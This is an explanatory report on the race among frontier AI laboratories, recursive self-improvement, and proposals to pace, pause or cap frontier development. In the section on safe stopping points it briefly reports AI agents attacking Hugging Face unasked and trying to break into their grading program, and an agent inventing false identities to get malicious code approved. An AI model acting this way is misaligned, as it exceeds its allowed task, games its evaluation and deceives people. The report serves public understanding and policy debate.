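# The race among frontier AI laboratories and whether competition lets them stop safely

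## The laboratories, the race and what a stopping point would be

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and all three use their current models to help build the next ones. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits on how fast or how far the industry should go. Executives, critics and governments disagree about whether competing companies could stop, and at what level of capability.

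### How the three companies came to compete

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the oldest of the laboratories, in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. OpenAI began in 2015, partly as an answer to Google. That May Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public by OpenAI and through a later lawsuit between the two men. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to his recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.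 Two months later Musk warned that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

Former OpenAI researchers, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 (CNA, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, the project from which ChatGPT grew, and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that his admirers see him as a safety-minded leader who broke away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by publishing its safety methods and attracting recruits who care about them, which pushes competitors to copy it. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) draws the harsher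 conclusion from this concession that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) in order to race to the top, and pulls the other companies along in both races.

The gaps between the companies are now small. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Late in 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 won over users, Altman declared a "code red" and set aside work on advertising, shopping and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). On 28 October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard that OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking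 as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported. About two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with a score of 65 to Carbon's 59, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. All three companies released new flagship models within ten days that November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Such rankings are a rough guide, since they leave out models that a laboratory has trained but not released.

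The competitors also have financial ties to one another. Google is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. By CNA's figures, it has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud. Judging by the release dates, these ties have not slowed either company.

### From the intelligence explosion to recursive self-improvement

There is no agreed test for AGI. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that he felt it was "close at hand", and someone with a stricter definition could disagree without disputing any fact about his models. Superintelligence is an even looser term, because it covers everything well above the human range. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how far above that range a model should go.

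The idea that links AGI to superintelligence dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would have to invent only the first machine, provided it was docile enough to let them keep control of it. The argument explains why machines would improve but not how quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process could be slow or eventually stop.

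In practice, the loop has started by degrees and earlier than in Good's account, where a machine must first surpass people. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei treats it as a spectrum, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At the mundane end, laboratories have for years used models to write code that filters training data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the far end, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervening or understanding what happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article from June 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the far end. This difference in usage explains why two people can look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether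 recursive self-improvement has begun.

Most current work falls between these extremes. The same article describes how an engineer's tasks change with seniority. A beginner fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network slows under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic's models now do a great deal of the first two kinds of work, and by May 2026 they had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, but people still made most of the choices. That summer, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* similarly reported that people in the industry selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics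 aren’t convinced*, that the code figure showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap".

Automation of AI research is a matter of degree, which makes it hard to set the clear limit that a rule against extreme automation needs. Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a newly trained frontier model to improve later models. The rule would then depend on when a model is first used in the research, so nobody would have to decide how much automation is too much.

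### Three ways in which progress could stop

A technical plateau is a levelling-off of AI capability caused by limits of the technology, whether or not anyone chooses to stop. Anthropic says the steep rise in capability of recent years could turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve, which would later flatten. More data and computing power might not give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then depend on a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design that all current frontier models use. Chip factories and electricity grids might also not expand fast enough. Anthropic thinks these outcomes are unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet begun to flatten.

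A chosen stop is different because developers could go further but decide not to. A single laboratory can stop tomorrow, but Anthropic thinks this would accomplish much less than a joint halt, since it would mainly change which company is in front. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

An imposed stop comes from someone with authority over the developer. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a model's release, training or use inside the company when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland agrees but expects bitter arguments over individual cases because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

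Evidence for one of these kinds of stopping does not carry over to another, though they are easy to confuse. A good argument that capability will level off has no bearing on whether companies can restrain themselves. A laboratory that halts because it lacks electricity has not shown that it would halt if it had plenty. A plateau may also be temporary, and the race would resume from where it stood once somebody found the missing idea.

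### What would make a stopping point safe

A safe stopping point is a level of capability at which developers could stop with acceptable risk and without a rival's advance forcing them to continue. Competitors must therefore have reason to stay at that level too.

Staying at a level of AI capability requires more safety than passing through it, because the risk accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that models at a certain level carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If that yearly risk stays constant, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent over a decade and about 40 per cent over fifty years. A laboratory that means to hold at a level for a long time therefore needs the yearly risk to be very low or to fall while it waits.

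The second condition is that each competitor has a reason to stay stopped. It might hold back because it cannot go further, because a regulator would punish it for continuing, or because it can see that everyone else has stopped and prefers that to a renewed race. Without such a reason, a competitor that continues while the others wait may take the lead, and Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

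A stopping point can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A technical plateau would meet the condition about competitors, since nobody could advance, but it might leave the world stuck at a dangerous level of capability. A single cautious company could stop at a safe level while its competitors kept going. A government order would address incentives better, but only for developers under that government's authority, and a US order would not bind Chinese developers.

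A level of AI capability can remain dangerous after developers stop training stronger models, because a pause on development leaves the existing models running. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses at length how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and the target had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. In another test, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed and Axios reported, an Anthropic agent invented false identities and tried to talk a real software developer into approving malicious code. The first case did little damage and the second no known harm, but a halt to new training would not have prevented either, because the models involved were already trained.

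Risk can also change while capability stays fixed. It can rise as more people use the models, run more copies at once, or steal them, and it can fall as defenders catch up. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of a security programme called Project Glasswing, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, so many that patching became the bottleneck. Holding capability at that level would give defenders more time to write patches, but it would also help attackers if they had a comparable model and exploited the vulnerabilities before they were patched.

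### Pacing, pausing and delaying

Much of the public debate conflates measures that differ considerably in strength. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A pause halts some or all work that raises capability, for a set time or until a condition is met. A delayed release keeps a finished model from customers, though its developer may still use it, including for research. A delayed training run postpones training a model but allows other research to continue.

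Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 includes examples of nearly all of them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models for a time. And it adopted a 14-day waiting period before new frontier models may work on their successors, which is pacing in the strict sense. UA.News called the training delay a "six-week pause", but a real pause would also have stopped the company's smaller-scale research, which went on throughout. The difference matters because, on Lifland's modelling, a training delay of that kind puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

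Some critics think even well-designed pacing is the wrong response. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver, who has no idea where the edge is, should stop the car. The comparison is more about where it would be safe to stop than about how rivals behave, since nobody can plan to halt just short of a dangerous level without knowing which level that is.

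There are three main positions in the dispute. The first is that competition drives all three laboratories into recursive self-improvement and leaves no level at which any of them could safely halt, so a stop would have to come from outside. Amodei holds the second, that a careful company should stay at the front and the leading developers should slow down together; Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a statement that it will not slow down alone. The third is that developers should not slow down at all. Its supporters include President Trump, who fears losing the American lead to China and whose view Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* as "whoever wins AI wins". The three sides disagree on six questions: whether AI-driven research speeds up without limit or levels off; when, if ever, competing firms would choose to stop; what a slowdown would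 achieve, and how much of that one company could achieve; how people and laboratories have actually behaved under competitive pressure; whether rivals could check one another and lawfully agree on a limit; and whether Chinese developers would overtake a slower United States.

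## The case that the laboratories cannot stop by themselves

The claim that no frontier laboratory can halt on its own is a claim about incentives. It does not require anyone at the companies to be reckless, and several of the people who make it work there or did until recently. They usually put it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A laboratory that is ahead of its rivals gains revenue, talent, investment and influence, and one that falls behind loses them.
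2. Using AI to do AI research is the strongest way to get ahead.
3. No laboratory can see whether its rivals have stopped.
4. At every level of capability, the danger added by one more step looks small beside the cost of falling behind.
5. So there is no level of capability at which stopping pays for a laboratory that acts alone.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Even if the first three hold, the race could still end, because a company might reach a level where it feared the next step more than a rival's success. The fourth premise rules this out at every level, however high, which is a strong claim. Whether it holds depends on when, if ever, competing firms would choose to stop. The second premise depends on how far AI-driven research speeds up, and the third on whether rivals could check one another. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies the first.

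### What a lead is worth

In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) puts the first premise in everyday terms: each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Leads at the frontier can last only weeks, as Gemini 4 Carbon's did, so a company that waits a month or two may well lose its place.

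Investors make it harder for the laboratories to wait, because the companies' valuations make sense only if they keep growing fast. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News. Two months earlier, Nolan (2026) had reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion, though its listing had slipped towards 2027.

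The stock market has already given some indication of how shareholders would react to a slowdown. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of several laboratories called for one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed by then, so the losses fell on other companies. Anthropic has since listed and now has to consider its own share price. It still announced its six-week training delay eleven days after the listing, so shareholders' expectations evidently allow a delay of weeks, but a year-long halt would be much harder to explain to them.

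Martin also cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment will reach as much as 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027. Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stopping would therefore hurt many people outside the laboratories, which gives governments their own reason to hesitate.

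Long computing contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic can meet its $114.5 billion commitment to Google's cloud only from sales or new investment, and a company with the best model can get both more easily. But a company can also use its chips to run existing models for customers instead of training stronger ones, and some proposals for a slowdown rely on this.

The laboratories also compete for researchers, partly by paying them in shares. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic's listing turned many of its employees into millionaires and some into billionaires. New Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned after four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation, though he still holds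 shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Paying in shares helps a company keep its researchers and gives them a personal stake in its growth.

Influence attracts even people who care little about money. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that around 2017 OpenAI, where he is now chief scientist, sought far more computing power than it had planned. The company saw no other way to be at the frontier and have a say in how AGI affected the world. Someone whose main concern is safety can reason the same way, so that concern becomes another reason to keep up.

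### Why one more step looks worth taking

Pachocki now applies the same reasoning to automated research. He writes that OpenAI directs its work towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". It could make its models better at mathematics if it concentrated on that, but it has put automated research, including safety research, first. He adds that he does not think a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively, so the course that makes sense for his company is one he would not choose for the field.

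The advantage is already visible, though incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents now handled most of them. But a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

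Unlike an ordinary product, a better research tool helps to make the next one. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a laboratory's research every six months. A competitor that halts for six months loses half a year of work, then restarts against a rival working twice as fast. If the gains from automation are modest or soon run out, the competitor loses little more than the six months.

Whether a laboratory accepts that cost depends on what the others are doing. Martin, a former US Treasury official, says the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, says that "intense competitive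 pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down.

Outsiders often learn about a training run only when the company chooses to tell them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model. According to Nolan, the run had begun eleven days earlier. A rival that had held back during those eleven days, hoping that OpenAI was also holding back, would have been mistaken.

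The fourth premise adds the danger to this calculation. Suppose that each new model brings a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe and that a company that skips one loses its place at the front. The risk may look tolerable each time, even as it accumulates. Skipping a model does not remove the risk if a rival trains something similar a month later, so the cautious company would give up its position to reduce the danger by much less than 0.5 percentage points.

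Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that all frontier companies underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He attributes the absence of a severe incident at Anthropic partly to luck. OpenAI's rules allow for this competitive pressure. Rodriguez notes that its 2025 safety framework lets it relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

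### Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki and Bengio

The argument reached a wide audience through Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts that drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought a private company had no right to start it.

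He made a more limited claim to Axios the next day. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast a competitor, but he expected that companies under pressure to race would cut corners in overseeing their models. His evidence is therefore a forecast by someone who knows the work, and he reports no particular lapse. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pressing on. If he is right, part of the race comes from mistaken beliefs about rivals, and better information could slow it.

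Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his reply, which said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that he later added that he considered present models low-risk and was worried about superintelligence that arose through recursive self-improvement. Hubinger thus agrees with Coxon about the danger but stayed in his job.

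Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He was speaking for himself, and added that the most senior employees are the most worried. Probabilities like Hubinger's are personal judgements, and many serious researchers would give much lower ones. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The argument about incentives depends less on the exact number than on the fact that people who think the risk is high keep building.

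Pachocki's position is harder to fit into the argument. He finds the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd, given the stakes, and believes that no laboratory understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until there are shared safety standards, which he wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce. If a leading company did hold back alone for long, the argument's conclusion would be false. But Pachocki also says the best reason he knows for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Each advance by a rival makes that reason more pressing.

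Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI companies admit the risk of catastrophe and then say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later, in an open letter to researchers (*Bengio*, 2026), he accepted that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in, but he refused to treat those constraints as an excuse. Each American company says it must be first because only it will behave well, and all of them say the United States must beat China. Bengio rejects both claims, arguing that no company and neither country is ready to build advanced AI systems safely.

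Yoshua Bengio does not expect governments to regulate in time, so he asks researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He concedes that those who stay have far more information and resources for doing good. He has an interest in their leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design and would like to hire them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. A walkout would put pressure on the companies by making talent scarcer, but it could also leave them with fewer employees inclined to object.

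In the letter Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was focus on making their own work as safe as possible. Both men think this is a mistake. Coxon thinks agreements to slow down have become more feasible among American laboratories since the attack on Hugging Face. He is more worried about a global race, which he thinks might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. So the people who did most to spread the argument hold a weaker version of it. They believe that companies under these pressures will probably not stop in time, but they don't claim that no stopping point exists.

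### A pause first, then an agreement

If no company will stop alone, the natural remedy is to stop them all at once. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that by September 2026 executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written one of the most detailed proposals for doing so.

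Lifland, a member of the group, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. It would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The two governments would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down as well. Lifland calls this fallback Plan B.

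He puts an agreement first because he thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, as nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for long enough by relying on its lead alone. Someone who expected the alignment problem to be solved within a year would have much less need of China's consent.

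Lifland names two possible agreements. The first, Plan A, comes from a long scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, frontier development stops for a couple of years while the countries involved set up safeguards and ways to catch cheats. The second, Plan S, would create a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the total number of calculations in a training run. Its members would track AI chips, check how their owners used them and ban research that led towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

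Semafor's *View* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed. A second criticism would apply even if they did. The plan lets companies keep devising new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forbidden techniques and unused computing power therefore accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a single defector could put all the forbidden techniques to work at once and might reach superintelligence within a week. A long pause could make cheating more rewarding each year, unless the agreement also limited the stock of chips and techniques. The third premise would then apply again, and more strongly, because each country would have more to fear from a rival it could not see.

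### How compute caps would work

A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use for AI research and development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a version that the US government could impose before any international agreement. This version would require companies to use most of their computing power for other things.

At least 70 per cent would go to external inference, or running finished models for outside customers. Another 25 per cent would go to safety research that the company has to publish, leaving about 5 per cent for making models more capable. For a complete but temporary pause, the government could raise the share for customers to 100 per cent. Companies would keep earning revenue in either case. Auditors with extensive access would check that the outside customers were real.

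A company could try to evade the first requirement by having a friendly outside firm use its models to produce training data and send the data back. The proposal therefore forbids companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. A regulator would also struggle to enforce the share for safety, because most research improves both safety and capability. The group's answer is to have companies publish this research, so that a company that used its safety allowance to make models more capable would pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors.

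Researchers who must publish everything may avoid testing the company's most advanced code, which would make their safety work less relevant to the models that matter. Auditors could allow a researcher to keep particular details secret. The group suggests starting with a share of only 5 per cent, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising it to 25 per cent once the rules seemed to be working. The government would also measure the models' capabilities regularly and adjust the shares in response.

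An alternative is to restrict which models may assist with research. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer waiting period than Amodei's. This would slow progress most where automation was speeding it up most. Sceptics who doubt that automated research will ever matter much would lose little by accepting the rule, since they would expect it to slow research very little.

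Under these limits, the companies keep the revenue from customers but lose much of the advantage from automated research, and auditors can tell each company that the others are complying. So a company that holds back no longer gives up its place to a rival that does not. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends a similar design, with a hard cap on the total computing power used for research and a progressive tax below it.

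Amodei prefers a different kind of limit, under which a regulator would stop companies from training or using models above certain capability levels unless their safety measures had kept pace. Such a rule depends on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In August the AI Futures Project still regarded a well-run version of this approach as the ideal. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company posed, and the government would set a maximum.

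The group's worked example supposes that a full-speed advance from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take eighteen months and carry a 75 per cent chance that AI permanently takes control. Regulation might lower this risk to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that risk among three companies gives each a limit of roughly 1 per cent per month. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

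By December Lifland was arguing that pacing by safety case was not the right approach for now. The August proposal already contained most of the likely reasons. Risk estimates are subjective, and companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. Few institutions are competent to make the estimates, and a government could misuse them to punish a company it disliked, whereas a percentage cap applies to every company equally. Auditors can also count chips and hours more easily than they can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

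The group acknowledges that caps have drawbacks. A constant percentage cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time would be most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A cap also doesn't make a company withdraw a model that has already misbehaved. The group still prefers caps because it judges that a crude rule people can enforce in 2027 may do more good than a precise one that nobody yet knows how to run.

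### Whether fear could make companies stop

The strongest reply to the argument is that a shared fear of disaster could lead the companies to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to race while its rival waits. But a company that expects the winner to lose control of what it builds would rather wait, as long as its rival waits too, because the disaster would ruin the winner along with everyone else. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both companies can stop if each is confident that the other will.

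This bears directly on the fourth premise. Fear of a catastrophe can make a company stop, but not necessarily at a safe point. A company that values staying ahead at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe will take a step that raises the risk by 1 percentage point and refuse one that raises it by 20. It will stop only when a single step adds more than 10 points, which is far later than anyone else would be comfortable with.

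Some events in 2026 support the reply. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company xAI agreed with him within twenty-four hours, according to Martin. But agreeing in public is easy, and OpenAI had begun training its next, more powerful model two weeks before his call.

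An earlier attempt to stop an arms race also failed. In 1946, a year after using two atomic weapons, the United States proposed placing such weapons under international control. Bengio recalls that the plan was dead within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would be the first to leave the race. Nobody could have doubted what the weapons did, but the two countries did not trust each other, so fear gave each a reason to arm.

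The same could happen among laboratories. Coxon describes people at Anthropic who understand the danger, expect others to be careless and conclude that they must get there first. Fear can produce restraint only if every company near the frontier feels it, including the least worried one, and each knows that the others are acting on it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports Altman's promise to admit independent evaluators alongside the statements of support. The promise may therefore matter more than the statements, since evaluators inside both companies could give each some evidence of what the other was doing.

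## The case for staying at the front and slowing down together

The heads of the three laboratories accept much of the argument that competition keeps them from stopping. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis described an intense commercial and geopolitical race in which advances were outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. But none of the three concludes that a careful company should drop out. Amodei makes the fullest case for staying at the front, and since September all three have said the leading developers need to slow down.

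### The race to the top

Amodei's case starts from the premise that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, as people often assume, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds AI, and a careful company can make the world safer than it would be without that company.

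Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe how one company's care about safety could spread to its competitors. The company publishes its safety techniques so that competitors can use them. It also adopts responsible practices that attract researchers and sometimes customers, and competitors that lose those people copy the practices. Its published analyses of its own risks help outsiders judge the whole industry. Amodei denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

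His most concrete example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to plan it. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will name whatever practice they think it values, which would give competitors a false idea of what recruits care about.

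Amodei is recalling his own experience, but something similar happened in public on 12 September. That morning he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that within a few hours Altman had called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Good practice can also start at other labs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei's November essay credits OpenAI with a new way of measuring models' capability.

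But a company at the front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. That would matter less if the safety standards at "the top" were good enough, but he thinks they are woefully inadequate, so the world takes on faster progress in exchange for precautions that would fail anyway. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. On this argument, Anthropic could settle for second place, or a share of first, and still spread good practice.

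Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or how much safer it has made them, and both would need to be known to settle the matter.

The mechanism is also limited because it spreads only practices that win recruits or customers and that competitors can adopt without losing much. Publishing a safety method is one such practice, and admitting evaluators may be another. Slowing down is not, because most customers want the better model, and a company that slows down to match a rival loses sales. Amodei seems to accept this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now says self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that ignored the standards could endanger the public. He wants the law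 to compel compliance, as it does in aviation and medicine.

Amodei still regards stopping as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment is weak because the company could lack a plan for building AI safely without believing that none is possible. Hubinger, its head of alignment science, says it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models.

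### From a conditional wish to a common position

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer to go more slowly if everyone else did, which did not commit either of them to anything. Anthropic went further on 4 June, when Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy, argued that a pause would give the world time to adjust, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They wanted a slowdown or temporary pause to be possible so that society and alignment research could keep up, but they did not ask for an immediate halt.

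They attached two conditions, according to Scientific American: the leading laboratories would have to take part, and there had to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. The treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles served as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who had doubted the significance of Anthropic's code figures, did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) observes that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the call as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

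These suspicions are all reasonable, but a sincere company would also make a conditional pledge if it feared being the only one to stop. Outsiders can judge a company's sincerity by whether it helps bring about the conditions it sets.

Less than a week later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He had earlier campaigned mainly for transparency. Now he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and he wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

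By mid-July all three chiefs had published proposals, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) matched each with an existing institution. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a US agency that could block a model from its first day. Hassabis preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices Wall Street under federal supervision. Altman wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and give only those that complied access to frontier models and markets. All three wanted outside tests before release, and none wanted a broad crackdown.

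Employees asked for something similar in their July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which made "pace" the usual word for what the industry wanted. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Pacing, in Eth's comparison, means that nobody should disable the brakes or bolt a rocket engine to the car, at least not one they can't turn off. Most of the signatories wanted better chatbots, doctors and science but did not want superintelligence in 2027. Another commentator in the same post had no idea how anyone would enforce such a speed limit or even measure the speed.

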